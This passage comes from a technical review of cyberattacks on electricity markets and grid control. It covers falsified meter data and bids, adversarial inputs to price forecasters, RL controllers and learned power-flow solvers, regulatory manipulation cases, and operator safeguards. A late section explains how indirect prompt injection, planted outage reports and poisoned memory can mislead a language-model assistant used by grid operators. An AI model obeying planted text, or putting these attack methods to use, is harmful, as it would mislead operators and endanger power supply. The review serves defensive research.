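The trade would be riskier in practice than in the example, partly because real-time prices often differ from day-ahead prices for ordinary reasons, and the effect of the false data would have to outweigh those differences. The attacker also needs considerable access. *A Taxonomy of Data Attacks in Power Systems* (Basumallik, 2020) lists the usual assumptions behind attacks on state estimation, which include at least partial knowledge of the network, access to meter readings, and knowledge of how the operator's software identifies each meter.

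Newer attacks need less knowledge of the network. In *Learning-Based Stealthy Load Redistribution Attacks for Market Price Manipulation in Smart Grids*, Anwar and Mahmood (2026) designed an attack in which the attacker eavesdrops on meter data to learn how each load affects the flow on each line. The attacker then raises some load readings and lowers others, leaving the total unchanged, so that an uncongested line appears full. On a 14-bus grid, the false data passed the standard check. Prices were the same everywhere before the attack. Afterwards they varied by location, which the paper calls significant, but they all stayed between about $37.50 and $40.50. A gap of at most $3 would earn a virtual trader no more than $300 an hour on 100 MW.

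None of these attacks targets a learned model. *Financially Motivated FDI on SCED in Real-Time Electricity Markets* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) describes a scenario closer to attacking a forecaster, in which a corrupt generator owner tries to mislead dispatch by falsifying the meter readings behind short-term load forecasts. If the forecasts came from a trained model, this would be an evasion attack with a financial motive.

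### Falsifying the bids

An attacker who can reach the market's computers could alter other companies' bids. In *Bid Modification Attack in Smart Grid for Monetary Benefits*, Khanna, Panigrahi and Joshi simulated this on a five-bus grid by changing three day-ahead load schedules by between 1% and 7%. The changes filled a transmission line to capacity in the day-ahead plan. When demand at two points then rose by 5% in real time, an expensive generator that would otherwise have stayed off ran at 20 MW.

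It is less clear that the generator's owner would profit. In the model, the generator costs $40 per megawatt-hour to run. Because it runs between its minimum and maximum output, it also sets the price at its location at about $40. The owner would make money only by offering the power at more than its true cost.

In some proposed retail markets, household devices would bid for power automatically. *Web-Based Platform for Evaluation of Resilient and Transactive Smart-Grids* (Neema, Vardhan and colleagues, 2022) simulated a local network with 109 homes and businesses whose air conditioners respond to prices. In one attack, false bids from buyers raised the market price, which benefits sellers.

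Another attack used prices to disrupt the network. False bids from sellers raised the price to its maximum at 10:00, so the air conditioners cut back to save money and the buildings warmed up. At noon the attacker suddenly lowered the price, and the air conditioners switched on almost together, causing a peak in demand. The attack worked even when the attacker controlled only 20% of the bidders. Checking each device for a fault would not have revealed the problem, because the controllers were responding to prices as their owners intended. The study doesn't establish whether the peak would have overloaded the network.

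Participants may also falsify their own data, and they don't have to break in because they have legitimate access to some of the market's inputs. *Adversarial attacks in demand-side electricity markets* (Melendez and Matamala-Aguayo, 2025) modelled participants who change this input data and found that microgrids could artificially lower their consumption by up to 12% without setting off alarms.

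### Turning a price forecast upside down

An attacker can also falsify a company's price forecast without tampering with the market itself. Kortmann and Cramer's *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* examines factories that shift their electricity use to cheaper hours, a form of demand response. The factories plan production before they know the next day's prices, so they rely on a forecast.

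The forecaster is a convolutional neural network that predicts all 24 hourly prices in Germany's day-ahead market at once. Its inputs are forecasts of demand, solar output, and onshore and offshore wind output, plus the previous day's prices. Kortmann and Cramer trained it on data from 2023 and 2024 and kept November 2024 for testing. Scheduling software then found the cheapest way for a factory to make its normal daily output at the predicted prices, within limits on its power use and product storage. The researchers calculated what each schedule would cost at the true prices.

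The attacker knows the forecaster completely and alters its inputs in ten small gradient steps. An untargeted attack pushes the predicted prices as far as possible from the original forecast. A "mirror" attack tries to turn the day's price curve upside down, aiming for

$$\hat{y}_t=\mu-3\,(y_t-\mu)$$

where $y_t$ is the original forecast for hour $t$, $\mu$ is the day's average, and $\hat{y}_t$ is the false price the attacker wants. If the average is €50 and the forecast for noon is €40, the attacker aims for €80. Cheap hours then look expensive and expensive hours look cheap, with the differences tripled.

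The researchers removed obviously impossible values from the false data, such as solar power at night. They judged that a person could miss changes of up to about a tenth of a standard deviation, but that larger ones were fairly easy to see.

The untargeted attack moved the price forecast two to three times as far as the mirror attack but cost the factories less. When the changes to the data were small enough to be judged stealthy, the untargeted attack left costs almost unchanged, and factories kept about 90% of their savings from demand response even under the mirror attack. When the changes were five times as large, the mirror attack eliminated the savings of the most flexible factories, while the untargeted attack still left more than 70%.

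The researchers also modelled four kinds of electrolysis plant. The table shows how much each saved in November 2024 compared with running steadily, and how much the mirror attack added to its costs:

| Plant | Savings without an attack | Added cost, stealthy budget | Added cost, five times that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlor-alkali | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
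| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen from water | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

The stealthy attack reduced each plant's savings by between 4% and 7%. The larger attack cost the aluminium plant more than demand response had saved it, so the plant would have been better off ignoring prices and running steadily.

More flexible factories could lose more money, but they kept about the same share of their savings under attack. The season mattered more. In summer, solar power strongly shapes the daily price curve, and the mirror attack could not easily invert it. Factories still saved money in that season, even with the largest changes to the data. In winter, the same changes reduced the savings to around zero.

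### Why a bigger error can cost less

Suppose the true prices over three hours are $20, $50 and $80 per megawatt-hour. A plant needs 3 MWh in total and can use at most 2 MWh in any hour. With a correct forecast it buys 2 MWh in the first hour and 1 MWh in the second, and pays

$$2\times 20+1\times 50=90\ \text{dollars}$$

Now an attacker adds $30 to every predicted price, so the plant expects $50, $80 and $110. The first hour still looks cheapest and the third most expensive, so the plant keeps the same schedule. It still pays $90 because it pays the true prices.

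If the attacker inverts the forecast instead, the plant expects $80, $50 and $20. It buys 2 MWh in the third hour and 1 MWh in the second, and pays

$$2\times 80+1\times 50=210\ \text{dollars}$$

The inverted forecast has an average error of $40, compared with $30 for the forecast that was too high by the same amount in every hour, but a much smaller error can cause the same loss. A forecast of $51, $50 and $49 is wrong by only about $21 on average, yet it still puts the hours in the wrong order, so the plant again pays $210. The decision loss is $120, compared with zero for the forecast that was too high in every hour.

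In general, if a plant must buy a fixed total $E$, adding $c$ to every price adds the same amount to the predicted cost of every schedule:

$$\sum_t (p_t+c)\,q_t=\sum_t p_t q_t+cE$$

Here $p_t$ is the price and $q_t$ is the amount bought in hour $t$. Moving the whole price curve up or down therefore doesn't change which schedule is cheapest. Much of the error introduced by the untargeted attack was often this kind of shift, which made the forecast look very inaccurate but changed few decisions.

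This protection depends on the fixed total. A factory that could cancel production when power seemed too expensive would react to a forecast that was $30 too high in every hour, as would a generator deciding whether to start.

Price forecasting research has paid much more attention to accuracy than to the decisions that depend on the forecasts, according to *From electricity prices to profits* (2026), a study of battery trading in Germany and Spain. A company that checks only its forecaster's average error could raise the alarm over a harmless shift in the forecasts and miss a smaller error that reverses its schedule. Profit alone isn't a reliable check either. *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies* (2026) shows that trading results can be a poor way to tell better forecasts from worse ones, and recommends evaluating forecasts and decisions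 separately.

The 90% figure isn't an upper limit for stealthy attacks. The mirror attack is a simple rule that ignores a particular factory's storage and production limits, and Kortmann and Cramer suggest that a more sophisticated attack could do more damage. But real attackers would rarely know the forecaster's internals. The researchers also judged stealth by looking at the data, not by running a detector, and didn't test trading closer to delivery.

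### Attacking a battery's trades

A battery trader is more exposed to errors in the ranking of prices, because its whole income depends on that ranking. In Cramer's *Adversarial Data in Demand Side Management*, an early version of this research, gradient attacks changed the schedules of a chlorine plant and a grid battery, causing considerable losses for the battery in particular.

Cramer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Demand Side Management of a Grid-Scale Battery Storage*, tested an attacker who knows neither the battery owner's price forecaster nor its trading software. The attacker sees the residual load forecasts (demand minus wind and solar output) that the owner receives and the trades the owner makes. The attacker trains a substitute model of the entire process on this data and uses the model's gradients to alter the load forecasts. The altered forecasts are meant to push the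 battery's trading toward a constant level, which earns little because it ignores price differences.

As well as flattening the trades, the attack made the battery charge when the price was at its peak, between 06:00 and 07:00 on one example day. Over 2019 as a whole, profits from two neural-network forecasters fell quickly and turned into losses as the changes to the data grew. Profits from LASSO, a form of linear regression that keeps its coefficients small, fell much more slowly because its predictions consisted mostly of a constant that false inputs couldn't affect. But LASSO also earned significantly less than the neural networks when nobody was attacking.

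These losses are hard to compare with the factories' results because the forecasters and attacks differ, and the battery study sets no threshold at which a person would notice the false data. An outsider would have trouble collecting enough of the company's past trades because traders usually keep them private.

Neither the factory attack nor the battery attack pays the attacker directly. If a hydrogen plant loses €40,900 in a month by buying at the wrong times, that money goes to whoever sold it the power. A competitor might be satisfied with hurting the plant, but an attacker who wants to profit needs a trading position that gains from the victim's mistakes. That would be easier if many automated bidders relied on the same forecast, because their mistakes could then move the market price, but neither study tests this scenario.

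### What regulators have caught

FERC's enforcement records include cases in which companies distorted the data that determined their payments. The cases involved a programme run by ISO New England, the regional grid operator, that paid large customers to reduce their demand. According to FERC, the programme measured each reduction against a baseline, an estimate of how much the customer would otherwise have drawn from the grid.

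Paper mills with their own generators could inflate that baseline. Suppose a mill uses 50 MW and generates 40 MW itself, so it normally draws 10 MW from the grid. While the operator is measuring the baseline, the mill cuts its own generation to 20 MW and draws 30 MW. When it later restores its generation, it draws 10 MW again and appears to have reduced its demand by 20 MW, although it has used 50 MW throughout.

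According to a 2012 FERC order, the agency's staff alleged that Rumford Paper then offered reductions every day at the minimum price to freeze the inflated baseline. The staff said that a consultancy, Competitive Energy Services, had advised on the scheme. FERC later found that both companies had received payments because of the inflated baseline. Akin Gump's *FERC Orders Civil Penalties and Disgorgement for Manipulation of ISO New England* (2013) describes a similar finding against another mill, Lincoln Paper and Tissue, which had also cut back its own generators when doing so made no economic sense.

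In its *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013), FERC ruled that Lincoln had broken the federal ban on energy market manipulation. The penalties far exceeded the gains. Lincoln faced a $5 million penalty and an order to give up about $379,000, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program* (2013). The consultancy faced a $7.5 million penalty, and its managing member, Richard Silkman, faced a $1.25 million penalty.

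FERC didn't necessarily collect these sums. Rumford agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and give up $2.8 million in profits, but *Rumford Paper Company Settles Market Manipulation Investigation* (Troutman Energy Report, 2013) reports that enforcement staff accepted about $3 million in total because the company was bankrupt. Woodlock's *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission v. Silkman* describes how Lincoln, Silkman and the consultancy contested their penalties in federal court.

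The scheme resembles data poisoning because the mills corrupted the usage history behind the baseline, which is a simple forecast of what a customer would have used. Their data stayed misleading for as long as the baseline remained frozen. But the meter readings were correct, because the mills did draw the extra power. A check for tampered meters would have found nothing, and encrypting the data wouldn't have helped.

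The comparison is weaker for an outsider attacking a neural network. The mills only had to control their own generators and understand the payment formula. They did not need to compute gradients, break into a system or know anything about other people's software. They were also registered participants paid under their own names, so investigators had an obvious place to start. A virtual trader who profited from false meter readings would also leave a record of trades, but investigators would still have to connect the trader to whoever falsified the data.

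A company can also influence prices without any false data. In *Opportunities for Price Manipulation by Aggregators in Electricity Markets*, Azizan Ruhi, Dvijotham and colleagues (2016) simulated firms that manage many small solar installations and batteries and hold back some of their output. Withholding no more than 1% often raised a firm's profit by more than 25%, because the remaining output sold at a higher price. The paper calls this perfectly legal, though a regulator might disagree if the firm's purpose was to move the price. Such a company has little reason to attack a neural network, but an outsider with no generation can't profit by withholding output.

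## Can automated dispatch itself be misled?

In simulations, researchers have used false readings to make learned controllers overload power lines, and have found demand patterns for which learned solvers exceed generator limits by hundreds of megawatts. Conventional dispatch software also produces bad schedules from bad data, but it correctly solves the problem it receives, while a learned system can add its own errors. A small falsification can therefore do disproportionate damage.

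### A simulated grid for testing controllers

Much of the research on learned controllers uses Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions built on a grid simulator called Grid2Op. Every five minutes of simulated time, the controller receives the state of the grid, including generator outputs, loads and the flow on each line, and then takes an action or does nothing. A run ends early if the grid blacks out.

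The controller can change how much generators produce, as ordinary dispatch does, and it can also rearrange the network. Each substation has two busbars, the conductors that join its lines together. Moving a line from one busbar to the other reroutes power without changing generation or demand. Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, used a test network with 36 substations and about 10²¹ possible layouts. That is too many to compare in five minutes, which is one reason for using reinforcement learning.

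Training rewards a controller for running the grid cheaply and gives it no reward after a blackout, but it doesn't rule out unsafe actions. A controller can therefore get a high average reward and still respond badly to conditions that were rare in training.

### False readings

In *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021), Chen, Arnold and colleagues falsified learned controllers' readings by about 5%. The simulated grid kept responding to the true conditions, so any damage came from the controller's own actions. The attacker didn't know the controller's internals but could query it to estimate its sensitivity to each reading. Finding the false values took less than half a second per step. The researchers call this setting realistic, though a grid operator would have little reason to let outsiders query its controller.

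Their main test was voltage regulation, in which a controller adjusts generators and batteries to keep voltages and line flows within limits. They compared two learned controllers, trained with the reinforcement-learning methods PPO and A2C, with one that calculates its actions from a simplified physical model of the grid. The scores are penalties, so values closer to zero are better:

| Grid and controller | True readings | Random changes | Attacker's changes |
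|---|---|---|---|
| 6-bus, physical model | −0.67 | −0.71 | −0.73 |
| 6-bus, PPO | −0.13 | −3.11 | −5.91 |
| 6-bus, A2C | −0.31 | −0.76 | −3.06 |
| 39-bus, physical model | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |
| 39-bus, PPO | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |
| 39-bus, A2C | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |

On the small grid, both learned controllers beat the physical model when readings were true but did far worse under attack. On the larger grid, the attack raised the physical model's penalty by about 70% and multiplied the learned controllers' penalties by more than five. The averages are noisy, since PPO on the 39-bus grid apparently did better with random errors than with none. But noise is unlikely to explain such a wide gap under attack.

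A second attack aimed to overload a specific line on the 6-bus grid. The false readings made the PPO controller charge a battery during peak demand, when the line leading to it was already heavily loaded. The line was overloaded for more than 8 of 24 hours. This shows that an attacker can make a controller overload a chosen piece of equipment. The duration is a poor guide to how long an overload would last on a real network, because a six-bus grid has few alternative routes for power.

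Chen and colleagues also attacked a controller trained for L2RPN. Its average reward fell by 79%, and the grid stayed up for about 5 steps instead of 18. Eighteen steps is only an hour and a half, so the controller performed poorly even without an attack. It also rated its best few actions as almost equally good, so a small change in the readings could switch it from one to another.

### Attacks on competition winners

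Pan and colleagues tested much stronger controllers, including the winners of two 2020 L2RPN competitions. Their attacker disconnected lines in the simulated grid instead of falsifying readings. It was itself a reinforcement-learning model, rewarded whenever the controller did badly. It could disconnect a line once every 50 steps (about every four hours) and choose from only about a sixth of the lines. The researchers excluded lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout.

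The table shows how many steps the grid lasted on average, out of a possible 864 (three days):

| Controller | No attack | Random disconnections | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST, winner of one 2020 competition | 738 | 55 | 35 |
| PARL, winner of the other | 864 | 104 | 7 |

The trained attacker usually caused a blackout with a single disconnection, which is a serious failure because operators normally run a grid so that it can survive the loss of any one line. For the KAIST controller, random disconnections caused most of the damage, so its main weakness was that it couldn't cope with losing lines, even ones chosen at random.

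Keeping the controller secret gave little protection. An attacker trained against a copy of the KAIST controller also defeated the third-placed entry, from the Nanyang team, cutting its survival from 451 steps to 98. In the same test, the KAIST controller lasted 18 steps. The Nanyang controller was much weaker without an attack but lasted longer under one, so an operator who chose by competition score would have picked the controller more vulnerable to the attack. Pan and colleagues suggest that Nanyang benefited from combining two agents and using whichever predicted the better result.

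### What adversarial training recovered

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it learns. Pan and colleagues first trained the KAIST controller normally, then continued for as many rounds again while an attacker disconnected lines. They evaluated the results separately from the earlier tests, so the starting figures differ slightly:

| Attacker used in training | No attack | Random disconnections | Trained attacker |
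|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 46 |
| Random | 746 | 102 | 24 |
| Trained | 864 | 308 | 333 |

Training against the strong attacker extended the controller's survival under attack from about 4 hours to 28. The controller also improved when nobody was attacking, completing every test without a blackout. Extra training alone doesn't explain this second improvement, because the controller trained against random disconnections barely improved in normal conditions, and may even have become more vulnerable to the trained attacker.

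Twenty-eight hours is still less than half of the three days. The attacker also stayed the same throughout the controller's training, so a new attacker trained against the improved controller might find weaknesses the old one missed. Pan and colleagues leave training the two in alternation to future work. Since the controller practised with lost lines, its improvement doesn't show that it would resist false readings.

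### When the attacker chooses the moment

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust but doesn't specify how to measure robustness. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, propose measures for grid controllers. They measure robustness by how much of its normal performance a controller keeps when its inputs are false, and resilience by how far performance falls and how long it takes to recover.

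They tested an existing L2RPN controller on a 14-bus grid, in 35 runs of up to four simulated weeks. Only the readings were false, and they came from three sources:

- Random faults made readings disappear or take wrong values, for half an hour on average.
- A gradient attack changed readings by up to 10% at every step, using essentially the same method as Chen and colleagues.
- A trained attacker decided at each step whether to interfere and how.

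The controller mostly kept more than 90% of its reward and survival time under random faults and the gradient attack, but less than 30% of both under the trained attacker.

The gradient attack changed fewer than 2 actions per 1,000 steps, while the trained attacker changed 53. But the number of changed actions doesn't fully explain the damage. At the second-highest fault rate, random faults changed 27 actions per 1,000 steps, about half as many as the trained attacker, and did little harm. A wrong action that may do almost no harm during a quiet hour can start a blackout when the grid is strained.

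The trained attacker also had the advantage of being able to replace a reading with zero or a very large number, which a simple range check would probably catch. The study doesn't separate the effects of better timing and more extreme false data, so it is unclear how well the attacker would do if it had to stay within 10%.

Recovery time also varied. Tjhay and colleagues compared the state of the grid with its state in a run without false readings, and measured the time from the greatest difference to the closest match that followed. Recovery averaged between one day and a day and a half under random faults and the gradient attack, and nearly four days under the trained attacker. The size of a disturbance was a poor guide to how long it would last. In one run, the grid recovered from a large disturbance in 20 steps but then took 200 to recover from a smaller one.

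The gradient attack had a weak effect, while Chen and colleagues caused a 79% loss with a smaller budget. These results are hard to reconcile unless one controller is much easier to mislead than the other. A controller that withstands one published attack may still fail badly against another.

### A battery that charges at the wrong time

Learned controllers can also manage customers' equipment. Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024), in *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attacked controllers that set when a single building's battery charges and discharges. The controllers used 31 inputs, including weather, electricity prices and solar output, based on records from California. Without an attack, one of them cut the building's electricity consumption by 12% compared with having no controller.

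A standard attack changed about 99% of this controller's actions, but consumption rose only to 91%. Most of the changes were small, such as charging slightly faster than planned, and did as little harm as the untargeted attacks on factories' price forecasts.

The strongest attack pushed the controller toward the worst available action at every step and more than tripled consumption. It would have been obvious, however, because it changed the temperature readings by several degrees each time.

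The researchers then designed an attack with the simpler aim of making the battery charge when it should discharge and discharge when it should charge. Against a controller that could choose any charging rate, an ordinary gradient attack reversed 27% of these decisions. The new attack reversed 96% with the same budget and raised consumption from 102% of the uncontrolled level to 124%.

A stealthier version of the attack increased consumption by nearly 10%. Taken together, its false readings passed a statistical comparison with the true ones. They failed a second comparison, of how much the readings changed from one step to the next, because the attack calculated each step's false values separately. Both tests gave the defender an unrealistic advantage because they used the true readings, which a real defender wouldn't have.

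Limiting the controller to 20 fixed charging rates reduced the damage from stealthy attacks to about 3%, with almost no loss of normal performance. It also helped against an attacker who knew only the controller's past inputs and actions and used them to train an imitation of it. This attacker needed changes about four times as large as the stealthy ones to cancel the controller's savings.

Adversarial training was less clearly worthwhile here than in the L2RPN tests. It reduced the harm from every attack, but the resulting controller used more electricity in normal operation, and under some attacks it still used more in total than a controller without the training. Broda-Milian and colleagues don't recommend adversarial training as a general defence against attackers who know the controller's internals, although it worked well against the imitation attack.

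A 10% increase in one building makes no difference to a grid. The paper cites a simulation of the Polish grid in which an attacker who controlled less than 5% of total load could cause cascading failures with the right timing. To do that through home batteries, an attacker would have to mislead a very large number of controllers at once.

### Simulating an action before taking it

A controller can simulate an action before taking it and reject it if the result looks dangerous. Some L2RPN entries from 2022 onward combined this simulation with a neural network that guided a search through possible actions, much as game-playing programs do.

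In *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026) built a controller that relies on simulation alone. They entered it in this year's competition, which uses a 118-bus grid, week-long runs and an automated opponent that disconnects lines. Fast approximations and a conventional optimisation program propose promising actions. The controller simulates each one over the next ten minutes and picks the one with the lowest combined penalty for overloads, wasted renewable energy and changes to generator output. It kept the grid running for the full week in 189 of 208 final tests and made 99% of its decisions in less than 0.77 seconds.

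The researchers tried adding learned parts. A network that proposed extra actions brought no measurable benefit, and the best learned method for ranking actions only matched their hand-written formula. A network that chose actions without simulating them got worse with training. The researchers stress that these results apply to the models they tried, not to learned control in general. Still, the results should surprise anyone who assumes that the best automated controllers must be neural networks.

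The 189 completed runs are weaker evidence about attacks than they seem, because the controller takes advantage of a competition rule that a real attacker wouldn't follow. The opponent can't attack a region if one of its vulnerable lines is already disconnected, so the controller keeps one line in each region switched off. In a separate set of 764 runs, this reduced the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62. The controller completed 706 of those runs with this tactic and still completed 679 without it.

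The opponent disconnects lines but does not alter the data. Altered data could mislead the controller, because its simulation starts from the current readings and a forecast for the next hour. Suppose a line can carry 100 MW and is carrying 98 MW, but a false reading puts the flow at 93 MW. The controller considers an action that would add 5 MW. The simulation predicts a flow of 98 MW, so the controller accepts the action, and the line ends up carrying 103 MW.

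Simulation can therefore catch a neural network's bad choice but not a false reading that both the simulation and the network use, though it tends to limit the damage from one. In this example, a reading that is off by 5 MW causes a 5 MW error, whereas a learned controller that reacts directly to its inputs might respond to the same reading with a completely different action.

### Why an accurate solver can still break a limit

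Learned solvers can be very accurate on average and still give dangerous answers for a few unusual inputs, even when their training data is clean.

Suppose a solver sets the output of a generator that can produce at most 90 MW. Demand $d$ is always between 60 and 100 MW, and training has produced the rule

$$\hat{p}=50+1.5\,\max(d-70,\,0)$$

If demand is spread evenly over that range, the rule breaks the limit in one case out of twelve, and the average violation over all cases is only 0.2 MW. But at a demand of 100 MW, it calls for 95 MW, 5 MW more than the generator can produce.

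In this example, it is easy to prove that 5 MW is the worst case. The term $\max(d-70,0)$ works like a neuron that is either off or on. When it is off, the rule always gives 50 MW. When it is on, the output rises linearly with demand and is highest at the top of the range. These two cases cover every possible demand.

Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, applied this idea to networks with 150 neurons. They represented each neuron with a variable that is 0 when it is off and 1 when it is on, then had optimisation software solve

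$$\max_{d\in\mathcal{D}}\ \max\bigl(\hat{p}(d)-p^{\max},\ p^{\min}-\hat{p}(d),\ 0\bigr)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of all permitted demands, and the expression measures how far any generator goes beyond its limits. The software can rule out large groups of on-off combinations without testing each one. Its answer is a certificate, a proof that no permitted demand leads to a larger violation. Computing a certificate took about five minutes on average.

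The researchers let each load vary between 60% and 100% of its maximum. The table shows violations of generator limits in megawatts:

| Test grid | Total maximum load | Average violation | Largest in 100,000 samples | Certified worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39-bus | 6,254 | 0.7 | 52 | 271 |
| 57-bus | 1,251 | 0.2 | 4 | 24 |
| 118-bus | 4,242 | 8.2 | 149 | 998 |
| 162-bus | 7,239 | 9.1 | 228 | 1,563 |
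| 300-bus | 23,526 | 15.3 | 475 | 3,659 |

On the 118-bus grid, the worst-case violation is more than 120 times the average and equals almost a quarter of the maximum load. The largest violation found in 100,000 samples was less than a sixth of that worst case. The largest violation often occurred at the generator that balances the system, because it must make up any difference between demand and the output that the neural network assigned to the other generators.

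Sampling misses these cases because they lie at the edges of the permitted range. The 118-bus grid has 99 loads, and setting each to its minimum or maximum gives about 6 × 10²⁹ combinations. Random samples almost never land near the worst one, but an attacker with access to the solver's internals could calculate it.

The certified figure is an upper limit on what such an attacker could achieve. To reach it, the attacker might have to falsify dozens of loads in a pattern that real demand would rarely follow, since neighbouring loads tend to rise and fall together. The certificate also takes the demand figures as given.

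Venzke and colleagues found a partial remedy in training the network on a wider range of demand than it will face in use. On three of the grids, using the solver only for loads between 68% and 92% of their maximum cut every worst case to less than a fifth of its original size. An operator could then switch to a conventional solver on days with more extreme demand. For the 57-bus grid, the researchers proved that no permitted demand would overload a line.

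### Reducing the worst case during training

These certificates cover a simplified form of optimal power flow that ignores voltage. Studies of more detailed versions usually report results in per-unit, or multiples of a standard base value. For voltage, the base is the normal voltage for that part of the grid, so a change of 0.04 per-unit is 4%, or about 5.5 kilovolts on a 138-kilovolt line. For power, test grids commonly use a base of 100 MW.

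Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, included the worst case in training. Finding it exactly would take too long to repeat thousands of times, so they enclosed the network's output between simpler functions and used those to calculate a limit that is never smaller than the true worst case, though it can be much larger. They then trained the network to reduce both the ordinary error and this limit.

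They tested solvers that predict generator outputs and solvers that predict the voltage at every bus. After training, they used slower and more precise software to calculate tighter limits. The table shows these for violations of generators' power limits, in per-unit:

| Test grid | Predicts outputs, ordinary training | Predicts outputs, worst-case training | Predicts voltages, ordinary training | Predicts voltages, worst-case training |
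|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57-bus | 2.37 | 1.31 | 68.89 | 0.73 |
| 118-bus | 6.06 | 1.14 | 70.98 | 2.32 |
| 300-bus | 29.73 | 16.50 | 171.85 | 17.20 |
| 793-bus | 38.86 | 4.11 | 3,820 | 4.66 |

In the improvement from 3,820 to 4.66, the first figure is so large mainly because the software ran out of time before it could prove anything useful. It would mean a violation of about 382,000 MW on a grid whose entire load is 13,218 MW. In 5,000 test cases on the same grid, the largest violation was about 0.75 per-unit with either kind of training. On the 57-bus grid, the largest violation rose from 0.10 to 0.30. Much of the benefit is therefore in what engineers can prove about the solver, and the tests don't show that its typical mistakes became smaller.

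A proof can still help an operator decide whether to rely on a solver, but some of the guaranteed limits remain too loose to help. The guaranteed limit on voltage violations for the 793-bus grid fell from 53 to 0.35 per-unit. Grids normally keep voltages within several per cent of their standard value, so a possible violation of 35% gives little reassurance. Giraud and colleagues accept that this limit might need to fall further before widespread use. They point out that software can cap a generator's output, whereas voltages and line flows depend on the state of the whole grid and are harder to correct.

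Worst-case training also worsened the match between supply and demand in places. For the 793-bus solver that predicts voltages, the average mismatch at individual loads grew from about 10% to 15%, although the errors largely cancelled out across the grid.

In *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model* (February 2026), Parker attacked a network that calculates the voltages and power flows for a given set of loads and generator settings. Such a model doesn't choose the dispatch, but an operator could use it to check one. On a 14-bus grid, Parker found inputs that produced errors of up to 0.08 per-unit in voltage and 3.7 per-unit in reactive power, the part of electrical power that supports voltage but does no useful work. A voltage error of 8% could make an unsafe voltage look normal.

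Parker also searched for the smallest change to a training example that would meet the study's conditions for an adversarial input. Changing the voltage at one bus by 0.04 per unit was enough. This change is small enough to pass for normal variation, so a range check on the voltage might not catch it.

Parker's results also matter for controllers that simulate their actions before taking them. If they use a learned model for the simulation to save time, an attacker may be able to manipulate both the controller's choice of action and the simulation meant to check it. A conventional power-flow calculation is slower but doesn't have this weakness.

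### How false information reaches a language-model assistant

Language-model assistants accept a much wider range of inputs than controllers and solvers. An assistant may use live grid measurements, weather forecasts and market data along with operating manuals, outage reports and equipment suppliers' documents. Rojas and colleagues describe its answer as

$$y=H_\theta(x,c,z)$$

where $x$ is the operator's request, $c$ is the context, such as retrieved documents and saved notes, and $z$ is the output of tools such as a power-flow solver. Someone who can't touch the request may still be able to influence the context or the data that the tools use.

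When the tools use false readings, they calculate a dispatch for the wrong demand, which the assistant then explains. The language model doesn't cause this error, but its fluent explanation could make the result more convincing.

Planted text can mislead a language model because the model processes its instructions and the documents it retrieves as one sequence of text, and predicts what should come next. Nothing in this process firmly separates a document to summarise from an instruction to follow. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection, because the attacker puts instructions in a document and waits for the model to retrieve it.

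Planted text can mislead an assistant without containing an instruction. For example, a false outage report might list a working line as disconnected. An assistant that relies on the report may leave the line out of its study, and the solver will then accurately calculate results for the wrong network. If the assistant saves the false statement in its long-term memory, it could affect later answers too.

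The solver-and-check design that Rojas and colleagues recommend protects against invented numbers. In their electric-vehicle charging test, a language model working alone left at least 7.5 times as much requested energy undelivered as the version with a solver. Both versions used the same data, so the comparison measures the model's own mistakes, not its response to falsified documents or readings. The check also does not detect information the assistant left out, so a summary can omit a warning even if all its figures are correct.

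Some researchers use language models to forecast wind power or demand directly. The solver offers even less protection in this case, because it can check a dispatch against line limits, but no physical law determines tomorrow's demand. Operators would have to catch a forecast distorted by planted text the same way as any other false forecast.

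## What safeguards do grid operators keep in place?

Grid operators have several safeguards that can keep a wrong forecast from causing a power cut. They designed these safeguards for bad weather, broken equipment and ordinary forecasting mistakes, but many work whatever caused the error. During Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, peak demand on PJM's grid exceeded the forecast by about 9,000 MW on two days in a row, and PJM shed no load. That storm and California's power shortage of August 2020 show how the safeguards perform when a forecast or schedule is badly wrong, although neither event was an attack.

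| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses | Treatment in attack studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several weather suppliers | One supplier's error | An error they share | Usually left out |
| Plausibility checks | Impossible or very unusual values | Small or ordinary-looking changes | Tested, and stealthy data often pass |
| Human forecasters | Familiar model biases | Plausible errors in unfamiliar conditions | Left out |
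| Reserve and spare capacity | Shortfalls smaller than the margin | Larger or simultaneous shortfalls | Usually a fixed margin |
| Later commitment | Errors found while plants can still start | Errors found too late | Left out of the Swiss load studies |
| Dispatch limits | Schedules that would overload equipment | Workable schedules for the wrong demand | Tested, often with false meter readings |
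| Contingency analysis | Conditions in which one failure would cause overloads | Many failures at once | Mostly left out |
| Frequency control | Sudden imbalances | A lasting shortage | Mostly left out |
| Load shedding | Any remaining shortage | Nothing, but customers lose power | Counted as damage |

### Three weather suppliers, one average

PJM starts forecasting demand six days ahead. According to PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott Event Analysis and Recommendation Report* (2023), three suppliers send it hourly weather forecasts for 28 weather stations. PJM averages these forecasts, giving more weight to suppliers that have performed better. Several models then use the averaged weather to forecast demand, and PJM combines their results in a second weighted average. The forecasts update every hour.

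If $T_1$, $T_2$ and $T_3$ are the three suppliers' temperatures and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1, the models receive

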